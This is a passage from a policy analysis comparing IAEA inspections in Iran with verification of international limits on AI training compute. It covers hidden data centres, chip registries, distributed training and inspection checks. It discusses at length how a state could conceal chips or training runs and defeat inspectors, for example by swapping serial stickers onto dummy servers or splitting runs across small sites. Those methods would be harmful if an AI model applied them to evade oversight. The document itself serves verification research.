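In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium particles at Marivan, and the Agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding, but it did not withdraw its assessment that undeclared nuclear work had taken place there. Iran still denied any nuclear activity or storage at Varamin and Turquzabad, and said it had done all it could to find out where the particles found there came from.

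### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran set out its legal case in its *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020). The Protocol requires the IAEA to give reasons for access, and Iran argued that copies of papers from foreign intelligence services were not a valid reason. Israel is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so in Iran's view Israeli allegations could not create duties for Iran under its agreement with the IAEA.

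Iran also noted that the Board had closed its consideration of Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, as part of that year's nuclear deal. Iran said that if the Agency could reopen the subject whenever somebody produced another document, Iran would have to keep disproving fabrications endlessly.

The worry about fabrication is reasonable, since a hostile government could forge papers to get inspectors into a rival's military bases. But the Protocol requires only a question or an inconsistency, and it doesn't limit where the Agency gets its information. Iran's duty to allow access also came from its own acceptance of the Protocol, not from Israel. The 2015 decision is a better argument, but it is hard to read that decision as a promise never to ask about places the Agency had not yet heard of.

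Environmental samples also let the Agency test intelligence without trusting whoever supplied it. The reactor-derived uranium found at Turquzabad was physical evidence that did not depend on Israel's documents being genuine. Clean samples from Varamin and Marivan would have embarrassed Israel and strengthened Iran's case, so Iran had good reason to let inspectors in if it was confident that the documents were false.

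### Visits to Iranian universities and companies

Iran received a large share of the world's complementary accesses while it applied the Protocol from 2016 to 2021. Iran's 2020 note lists 33 for 2018, which is 18% of that year's worldwide total of 183. Iran also received almost three-quarters of the complementary accesses in countries that had a Protocol but not yet the broader conclusion.

Those published figures don't identify the places, so they don't show whether any of the 33 were universities or private companies. The three locations visited in 2019 and 2020 are publicly known because they led to a dispute. A visit to a university laboratory would normally stay confidential if it resolved the Agency's question.

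In January 2006, during Iran's earlier period under the Protocol, inspectors investigating purchases by people connected to the military sampled vacuum equipment at a technical university in Tehran. The samples contained a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium. Iran attributed these to contact with contaminated centrifuge equipment, and in 2008 the Agency found this explanation consistent with the evidence and closed the question. At a university, inspectors may be most likely to find this kind of ambiguous trace, which can take years to resolve.

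### Iran withdraws access

Iran stopped applying the Protocol on 23 February 2021. It had never brought the Protocol into force, so it did not have to withdraw from a ratified treaty. Inspectors have carried out no complementary access in Iran since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). They also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges.

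Ordinary inspections of declared plants continued, but with less cooperation from Iran. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, as its basic agreement allows. In August 2024 the Agency asked to service its cameras at two workshops in Isfahan that made centrifuge parts, and Iran did not reply.

In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of the unresolved questions, which Director General Grossi delivered on 31 May 2025. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, he summarised its conclusions that Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in some of this work. The Agency could not tell whether that material was still outside safeguards.

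The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* replied that the report contained no evidence of diversion to military purposes. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* says the report had clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret programme. That is a fair reading, but not a very reassuring one, because inspectors had not been able to visit an undeclared site in Iran for more than four years.

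On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its basic safeguards agreement, the first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades (Alvira 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). The same day, Iran told the Agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. By the end of the month the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran.

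Some inspections resumed in August 2025. By mid-November, inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four facilities in Tehran, but none of the bombed facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). An agreement signed in Cairo in September was supposed to settle the procedures for inspecting the rest. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed another resolution against Iran.

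The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and verification stopped once more. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June. Later that month, Grossi signalled that they would also visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal to end the war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). By August, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation was insisting on a new protocol for wartime inspections before anyone could see the damaged plants, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

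The deadlock continued into late 2026. In November Iran told the Agency that talks about monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, Murphy reported from the Board's meeting on 19 November (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, and accused Iran of stonewalling.

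The Agency therefore cannot account for material it used to check routinely. When the bombing began in June 2025, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for about 17 months.

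The Agency also doesn't know the exact location of the new enrichment plant Iran announced at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Although Iran declared the plant, inspectors can check little without knowing where it is.

Iran's security argument is harder to dismiss than its legal objections of 2020. A report on where the surviving uranium is stored could help an attacker choose targets. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. But the Agency insists that nothing permits a state to suspend its basic agreement, even under attack. Keeping inspectors out also leaves other governments to guess where the uranium is, which could make another attack more likely.

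### How well clean-up works

The Iranian cases are a small but useful test of whether a government can remove the evidence before inspectors arrive.

| Place | When Iran altered or cleaned it | When inspectors got access for sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | Between March and August 2003 | August 2003 | Low-enriched and highly enriched uranium particles |
| Lavisan-Shian | Late 2003 and early 2004 | June 2004 | No evidence from sampling |
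| Turquzabad | From November 2018 | February 2019 | Several types of uranium particle |
| Varamin | 2004 | August 2020 | Uranium particles consistent with conversion work |
| Marivan | 2019 to 2021 | 2020 | Uranium particles, including depleted uranium |

Particles survived at four of the five places, including Varamin, where they lasted sixteen years after the demolition. The exception is the place where Iran razed everything and removed the rubble within months. A determined government with enough time can probably do the same elsewhere. But removing a whole building and the soil around it is expensive, and satellites may photograph the work. At Lavisan-Shian, the clean-up led inspectors to the site.

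Inspectors learned much less from the particles about what had happened to the uranium next. They proved that uranium had been at Turquzabad but could not find the containers. They also could not establish whether Iran had used up the uranium from Lavisan-Shian, mixed it with declared material or hidden it. Quick access matters even when traces last for years, because documents, machines and witnesses can be moved.

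### Where the leads came from, and what nobody found

These investigations started with information from outside the IAEA, not with inspectors happening upon a suspicious building. An exiled opposition group pointed to Kalaye Electric, and a private institute published pictures of Lavisan-Shian. Israel supplied much of the information behind the later cases. In South Korea, the people who had done the experiments reported them.

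Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran, shows how little the right of access achieves without a lead. According to Albright and colleagues, the Agency assessed that Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018. Iran began applying the Protocol in January 2016, and inspectors then made up to 33 complementary accesses a year across the country. The containers still stayed in Tehran for at least two more years, and inspectors visited the warehouse only after a foreign leader had named it on television.

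The Agency contributed a great deal after receiving the leads. It compared foreign documents with Iran's old declarations and years of satellite images, and tested the result with samples. This work provided evidence beyond Israel's accusation and Iran's denial.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because the number of secret sites that inspectors missed is unknown. If inspectors had confirmed five sites in a country, those could be all of them or a tenth of fifty, and the public record would look the same. The known cases are also the ones where secrecy failed, so they probably make concealment look harder than it is.

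Iran hid its enrichment plant at Fordow for years, including a period when it was applying the Protocol. It started building the plant inside a mountain as part of its weapons programme, and continued in secret after formally ending that programme in 2003. Western intelligence services found the plant several years later, and Iran placed it under safeguards only after its exposure in 2009.

### What a refusal proves, and what it costs

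A refusal is evidence of a violation, but how strong it is depends on how often innocent governments also refuse. Suppose the Agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a building holds something illegal. If guilty governments refuse access 60% of the time and innocent ones 20%, a refusal raises that chance to 43% (0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16)). That justifies pressing harder but doesn't prove guilt. If innocent governments almost never refused, the same refusal would be close to proof.

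When Iran refused access in 2020, it had a principled objection that an innocent government might share, but the samples later showed that it also had something to hide. Granting access is weak evidence of innocence, because a state can clean a site first, as Iran did at Turquzabad before letting inspectors in.

When a state refuses access, the Agency can take a series of steps, each of which depends on governments. The Director General first reports the refusal to the Board. The Board can then declare that action by the state is "essential and urgent", the basic agreement's wording for a formal demand, as it did for Iran in November 2022. If the state still resists, the Board can find it in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. None of these steps involves entering a site by force. Even the Security Council's inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, who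 had far wider powers, depended on Iraqi officials to let them in.

Pressure got inspectors into Varamin and Marivan in the months after the June 2020 resolution, but later pressure often backfired. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that after another critical resolution in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%. A state with a large declared programme can use it to retaliate when the Board asks about undeclared work.

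A state can also start preparing well before it receives the formal 24 hours' notice. The 2025 assessment contained what Albright and colleagues call conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask.

### Goldschmidt's case for stronger powers

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, concluded that the Protocol was not enough for a state that had already broken its safeguards agreement. A state can decline to sign the Protocol, or stop applying it, as Iran did. Even a state that applies it in full keeps rights designed for honest governments, such as advance notice and managed access. The IAEA had run into this problem in Iran by 2005, when it asked for interviews, purchasing records and visits to military workshops that went beyond what the Protocol required.

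In *Concrete Steps to Improve the Nonproliferation Regime*, a 2009 Carnegie Endowment paper, Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council decide in advance how to respond to non-compliance, by adopting a binding resolution that named no country. If the IAEA later found a state in non-compliance and asked for more authority, the Council would require that state to accept a "temporary complementary protocol". The protocol would give inspectors wider and faster access to places, people and documents until the IAEA was satisfied that the state's declarations were complete. Goldschmidt also wanted the state to suspend enrichment and reprocessing if it did not cooperate.

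The rule is attractive because governments would agree on it before they knew whom it would affect. In a crisis, the accused state's friends argue for delay and its enemies for punishment, and the argument can last for months, giving the state time to remove a suspect bunker. A standing rule would shorten that argument. It might also deter cheating, because a government would know that if it were caught, it would have to open its military workshops as well as its reactors.

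The political objection is that the five permanent members would have to support a rule that could later apply to their allies. The Council also cannot easily bind its own future votes, so if each case needed a further resolution, China or Russia could veto one on Iran and the United States could veto one on an ally. States without nuclear weapons might also resent new duties written by a Council whose permanent members are exempt from most inspections.

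An automatic penalty could also make the Board less willing to find non-compliance. South Korea's unreported enrichment was arguably non-compliance, and Goldschmidt has criticised the Board for not formally saying so. But the case involved about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, and the government was cooperating. If a formal finding had triggered years of exceptional inspections, even more members would have avoided calling it non-compliance. Goldschmidt's scheme would need a way to separate small, corrected failures from large, concealed ones, and the Board would then argue about that distinction instead.

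The hardest problem for the proposal is that Iran defied the binding resolutions it already faced. Between 2006 and 2010, the Security Council passed several demanding that Iran suspend enrichment and cooperate with the IAEA, but Iran kept enriching. A temporary protocol would have helped somewhat, by making Iran's refusals more clearly illegal and perhaps bringing sanctions sooner, but it would not have got inspectors into a site if Iran refused to let them in.

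Goldschmidt's plan therefore seems most useful for a state that has been caught and wants to repair its reputation, or one that depends heavily on trade and fears sanctions. South Korea was such a state in 2004, and it opened its laboratories voluntarily.

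## Could large amounts of AI compute go undeclared?

A government would find it very hard to hide one of the largest AI data centres, which can use as much electricity as a city. A few thousand chips would be much easier to hide, especially if they were spread across several buildings, and they are enough to exceed some of the limits lawmakers and researchers have set or proposed. Better training methods are also reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model.

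### Three kinds of undeclared compute

If an agreement capped training runs and required states to report large stocks of chips, one way to cheat would be to run an unreported data centre. It would be the closest equivalent to an undeclared nuclear site such as Fordow, because inspectors would have no address to visit.

A state could also report a data centre and then quietly remove some of its chips, or fail to list chips it had already bought. The nuclear equivalent is spent fuel missing from a cooling pond. If sales records show 10,000 chips and inspectors count 9,000, the inspectors know that 1,000 are missing but not where they are.

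The state could also keep every chip at its declared location but use the chips for a forbidden training run. This resembles the secret misuse of a declared enrichment plant. In both cases, inspectors know the location and can count the machines, but they must also find out how the machines have been used.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem similarly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. To show that there is no undeclared AI work, a verifier has to both account for everything known data centres do and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

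For known data centres, the evidence comes mostly from the operator's records, which log each job and the chip-hours it used. The verifier checks the log and calculates whether the unexplained chip-hours could add up to a forbidden run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, and argue that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. For a company with 500,000 chips, 6% is 30,000 chips, nearly enough for the large training run worked out below.

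The tools for this kind of checking aren't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would make declared sites fairly easy to check, because a data centre that is switched off draws little power, but it wouldn't help find undeclared ones.

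### How many chips a large run needs

The number of chips in a training run follows from a simple division:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) over that period therefore needs about 32,000 such chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 45 megawatts, roughly the average use of 37,000 American homes. If the developer divides the work equally among twenty sites, each needs about 1,600 chips and 2.3 megawatts, as much power as a large hospital or a medium-sized factory might use.

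The chip in this example is similar to Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its top speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, based on figures in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the example counts only about 40% of that speed as useful.

Newer chips do more operations a second. According to Rahman, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can do up to 1.62 × 10¹⁷, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per chip. If the chips do useful work at 40% of that speed, the same run needs about 14,300 of them. Assuming each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, they draw about 29 megawatts in total. Split across twenty sites, that is about 710 chips, or ten racks, and 1.4 megawatts per site.

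Smaller runs need proportionally less. The table gives the requirements for a 90-day run at three sizes that appear in laws or proposals.

| Operations | Where the figure appears | H100-type chips | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 32,000 (45 MW) | 14,300 (29 MW) |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 3,200 (4.5 MW) | 1,430 (2.9 MW) |
| 10²⁴ | Ban proposed by MIRI researchers in 2025 | 320 (0.45 MW) | 143 (0.29 MW) |

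The figures in the Californian and European laws help determine which developers must report incidents, test their models or meet other duties, but the laws don't forbid runs of these sizes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. Its researchers have proposed an international treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations.

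A patient developer could use fewer chips for longer. Normally this is a bad idea, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake a slow run. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip performance per dollar + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would slow annual growth to 6% for chips, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which would raise T to about two years. In that time, 3,900 H100-type chips drawing about 5.5 megawatts could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. An agreement that slowed AI would therefore make small secret projects more worthwhile, although it would also give other governments more time to find them.

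### What would give a hidden data centre away

A data centre needs a large power supply, and it needs cooling equipment because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Satellites can photograph substations, generators and cooling units, and thermal cameras can detect a warm roof. Electricity companies know who their biggest customers are. Rahman concludes that nobody can hide a data centre of the size leading developers use.

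Smaller sites are harder to detect. Rahman also considers groups of about sixteen chips, which at 1.4 kilowatts each would draw about 22 kilowatts, and concludes that other governments could not detect them from their heat or electricity use. The 2.3-megawatt site is in between. Satellite images would show the building, but analysts might not be able to tell it from a factory, a cold store or an ordinary data centre that serves websites.

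Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 20,000 buildings that each use about 2 megawatts, and 20 of them hold secret AI chips. A test that flags 90% of the secret sites and 5% of the innocent ones would flag 18 secret sites and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged buildings would hold hidden chips. If a second test were equally good and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both tests would flag about 16 secret sites and 50 innocent ones, and inspectors could realistically visit all 66. In practice, the mistakes may well be related, since a factory that uses a lot of power may also have unusual cooling equipment.

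Financial records could provide that other test. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000 and roughly doubles this to include servers and networking, so the 32,000 chips in the main example would cost about $1.6 billion. A private company would struggle to keep a purchase that large out of its accounts, but a government could put it in a secret military budget. A purchase of 320 chips would cost only about $16 million, which is easy to miss in either a company's accounts or a government's budget.

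People who work on a secret project may also report it. If each of 200 staff had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With 20 staff, it would be 18%. The real chances aren't independent, because a government can choose loyal people, watch them closely and threaten their families. A single report might also go to an official who ignores it.

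These calculations rest on invented detection rates because good published ones are scarce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls it "highly unlikely" that a developer could keep a large scattered network secret, but gives no probability. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and rate the effectiveness of each as unclear. They consider satellite images a less robust supplement to these layers.

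Even with better detection rates, governments would still have to decide how much risk of cheating to tolerate. An article in War on the Rocks compares the problem to the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when each government's preferred number of inspections reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks produced only a partial ban, which left out underground tests because they were the hardest to verify from a distance. Governments negotiating about AI could similarly limit only the runs that need very large data centres.

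### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

A hidden data centre needs chips, so inspectors could look for missing chips instead of suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, pointing out that secret data centres may be hard to detect and that several small ones can work as one. Advanced chips, however, come through a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor. Nuclear inspectors have no equal advantage with uranium, which many countries can mine.

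The method resembles the accounts that states already keep for nuclear material. A registry would record who owns each chip and require the owner to report every sale, transfer and disposal. Inspectors would compare it with records from the chip factories, the sellers and customs:

unaccounted chips = chips delivered − chips found − chips confirmed destroyed

Suppose manufacturers' records show that 100,000 chips went to a country. Inspectors find 96,000 in declared data centres and confirm that the owners destroyed another 1,000. The remaining 3,000 are almost enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a warehouse operator who failed to file forms, but the inspectors can now ask the government where those 3,000 chips are.

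Customs data help only when chips cross a border. China's Huawei makes its own AI chips, so an inspector who relied on Chinese import records would miss them. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the fabrication plants as well, which would require access to some of the most closely guarded factories in the world.

After the first count, inspectors have to make sure the chips stay where they are. They could install cameras in each data centre and return to recount the chips, much as nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras on stored fuel. This requires no new technology, but a government would have to be willing to let foreigners into a great many data centres.

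A location check could do part of this work remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the signal takes 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

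The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Asia could not pass for one in California. The check gives only a rough area, so a chip that moved from a declared data centre to a hidden one across town would probably pass. This imprecision may make governments more willing to accept the system, because rivals wouldn't get an exact map of their data centres.

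Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's secret key as the main weakness. If a government extracted the key, it could use another device to answer the challenges from wherever the chip was supposed to be. Inspectors learn more when a chip stops answering. One silent chip may be broken, but 5,000 falling silent in the same month would warrant an investigation.

Another proposal would make chips stop working unless their owners regularly renewed a licence with the authority running the system. A missing chip would then become less useful with time, which counting chips alone can't achieve. But whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's computers, and few governments would accept that without a say in the decision.

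### Chips that escape the count

Many chips would already be in use when any registry began. Most of the largest buyers probably have good records, but some chips may have passed through resellers, bankrupt companies or rental firms. Owners may also have bought chips before any law required a record. Existing chips will lack secure location checks unless somebody adds a separate device.

Most known AI compute is in the United States and China, which have received 72% and about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. An agreement between the two countries would cover about four-fifths of this capacity. The remaining 18% is in dozens of other countries, and a developer in any of them could reach the table's smaller figures with a tiny fraction of it.

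Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that rate has held for long enough, roughly half of all capacity ever installed arrived in the latest nine months. This should help a registry, because the invoices are recent and the sellers still know their customers. If a government waits a few years to start, older, poorly documented chips will make up a smaller share of the total, but there will be many more chips to count.

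A small share of the world's AI chips can be enough for a hidden project. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-type chips and a registry finds 99% of them. The missing 1% is 200,000 chips, enough for six separate 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations each. To leave too few for one such run, the registry would have to find more than 99.8%. A single owner is unlikely to hold all the missing chips, so this overstates the danger from any one project, but it gives an idea of the accuracy inspectors would need.

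Smugglers already get around existing controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2025 American prosecutors charged people in several cases with illegally sending Nvidia chips there. Prosecutions are a poor guide to the total because they include only shipments that somebody noticed, but they show that a manufacturer's record of who first bought a chip may not be enough to locate it. An agreement that included China might reduce smuggling, because Chinese buyers could get chips legally if they declared them. Anyone who wanted chips for a forbidden run would still have a reason to smuggle.

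### Training spread over many places

Dividing a training run among several buildings used to be much less practical. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, over connections thousands of times faster than home internet. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Sites that combine results every twenty steps, for example, communicate one-twentieth as often. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work.

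Researchers have tried this on a fairly large scale. The main family of these methods is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. The largest published DiLoCo run that Rahman found is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters trained in 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing instead of waiting to communicate, and the model matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The run used about half the compute at which MIRI's researchers would ban training, and about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations.

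Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much further the methods could go. It assumes ordinary internet connections, groups of chips each no more powerful than sixteen H100s, and up to two years of training. Under these assumptions, the hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run above 10²⁴ operations, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. At 10²⁵, spreading the work costs about three times as much as doing it in one place, which would deter a business but perhaps not a government.

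The resulting models would be worse than those figures suggest. A small group of chips has too little memory to hold a model of the ideal size, so the developer ends up training a smaller one for too long. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion network would produce a model only about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a fifth of the legal threshold, although the network's actual operation count would exceed it.

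These numbers involve a good deal of guesswork. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies, and Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times bigger and up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator also assumes that the developer has all the good training text it needs. Rahman is confident that scattered training can pass the existing and proposed thresholds, but much less certain about exact costs above 10²⁶. Covenant-72B, released after Rahman built the simulator's first version, did better in some respects than the simulator assumed.

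The twenty-building example is easier than anything in Rahman's main results, because each building has about a hundred times as many chips as the groups in those results. Larger groups need fewer copies of the model and waste less work. An earlier study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which Rahman cites, found that developers could train one model across 23 very large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Nobody could hide that project, because it would use 10 gigawatts. But developers who have nothing to hide have much the same reasons to improve methods for training across distant sites as those who want to cheat.

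Monitoring internet traffic probably won't be enough to find undeclared compute. Training spread across many sites can use less bandwidth than an ordinary household connection provides, and most traffic is encrypted. Rahman puts more trust in chip tracking, whistleblowers, conventional intelligence work, and limits on the memory of unregistered groups of chips.

MIRI has already added such a limit to its proposed treaty. The original version required registration for any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s. The new one also covers any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and forces the developer to use five times as many sites.

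MIRI argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of locations, with technicians visiting each one, and that the organisers could never be sure everyone would keep quiet. This is persuasive for the largest runs, but much less so for a run just above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Rahman estimates that a run of that size would need only about $1.6 million of hardware under the original rule. Even if the new rule made the hardware several times more expensive, a handful of trusted people could look after it.

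### Better methods need fewer chips

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of its Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. This gives reason to doubt that the best AI models will need ever-larger training runs, which most people who worked on this problem assumed until recently.

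Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed more to recent gains than extra compute has. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

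Anthropic's figures may not apply to other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The figures also cover only "most" models, so some may exceed them. A state that stole or bought 30,000 chips would also need people who could use them as well as Anthropic does. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for producing training data and for the final run. A hidden project with just enough chips for one run would have to get its methods from elsewhere.

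An undeclared project might get its methods from published research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public in the meantime. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) objects that the plan is safe only if inspectors watch every group of chips big enough to use the published methods. That condition is harder to meet if the methods need 10²⁶ operations or fewer. Another reader concluded that a pause under the plan could not last as long as hoped.

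Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, was less worried. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that newer methods need about a third as many. On those figures, copying it would still take about 10²⁶ operations, or 32,000 H100-type chips running for 90 days. The figures are guesses about unpublished data, but the amount of compute someone would have to hide does depend on which abilities an agreement is trying to prevent.

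That amount will keep falling. Rahman uses an estimate that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, these reductions would take nearly six years and more than eleven. A treaty could lower its limits to keep up, but each lower limit would bring more universities and ordinary companies under the rules and forbid smaller projects, which are harder to find.

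A hidden project may not have to train a model from scratch, either. Developers usually start by teaching a model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Kaplan's data include three versions of Claude Sonnet, released in 2024 and 2025, that were almost equally good at predicting text. Their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability still rose from 130 to over 140. Kaplan uses this rise to show how much reinforcement learning can add. Rahman expects reinforcement learning to be easier to spread across many sites than the initial training.

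Because of this problem, MIRI's proposed treaty sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100s, at the useful speed in the main example, would reach that limit in about six months. Since the treaty requires registration only for groups of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, an owner could exceed the limit with chips they did not have to register.

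## What could inspectors learn at a suspected AI site?

Inspectors at a suspected AI site could soon work out its computing capacity, but they might never learn what the operator had computed. Uranium work sheds particles, and at several places in Iran these survived cleaning, refitting and even demolition. A training run leaves no such residue. The chips give off heat, but the building cools once the operator switches them off. The lasting traces are the logs, the training data and the finished model. The operator can delete the logs and data in minutes and carry the model out of the building. A model with 671 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Specialists can sometimes recover deleted files, but not if the operator encrypted the disks and then destroyed the key.

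Large numbers of chips are harder to get rid of. The twenty-building training run described earlier needs about 1,600 chips in each building, or 200 eight-chip servers. If a crew takes 15 minutes to unplug a server and load it onto a lorry, ten crews could empty one building in five hours. The same crews would need more than four days to clear 32,000 chips from a single large data centre. A day's notice may therefore be enough to strip a small site, but the operator would still leave behind transformers, cooling equipment and cables, and someone might notice the lorries.

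### A visit at 24 hours' notice

Inspectors could make these checks without any new technology.

| What inspectors check | What it could establish | What the operator could change in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | How much computing the site can do now | Empty a small site, or move some chips out of a large one |
| Serial numbers | Whether the chips are in the registry, and who should have them | Move labels between machines or bring in dummies |
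| Power and cooling | The most chips the site could run, and how much electricity it has used | Very little |
| Network links | Whether the chips could work together or with another site | Unplug cables and remove switches, but not dig up buried fibre |
| Purchase records | How many chips the owner bought, when and from whom | Destroy or forge its own copies, but not the seller's or the bank's |
| Staff accounts | What the project was for, and whether anyone has moved equipment | Send people away or tell them what to say |

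Serial numbers help inspectors identify machines only if the labels are on the machines they were issued for. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that cameras filmed one defendant and another person using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, and that the dummies later passed as real in a Commerce Department audit. The alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers. Fortune later reported that one defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, had pleaded not guilty.

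Inspectors could check for dummy machines by switching on a random sample and sending each chip the kind of coded challenge used in a location check. If 5% of the machines were dummies, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Like the location check, this test relies on each chip keeping a key secret, which Scher and Thiergart doubt existing chips could do against a highly capable government.

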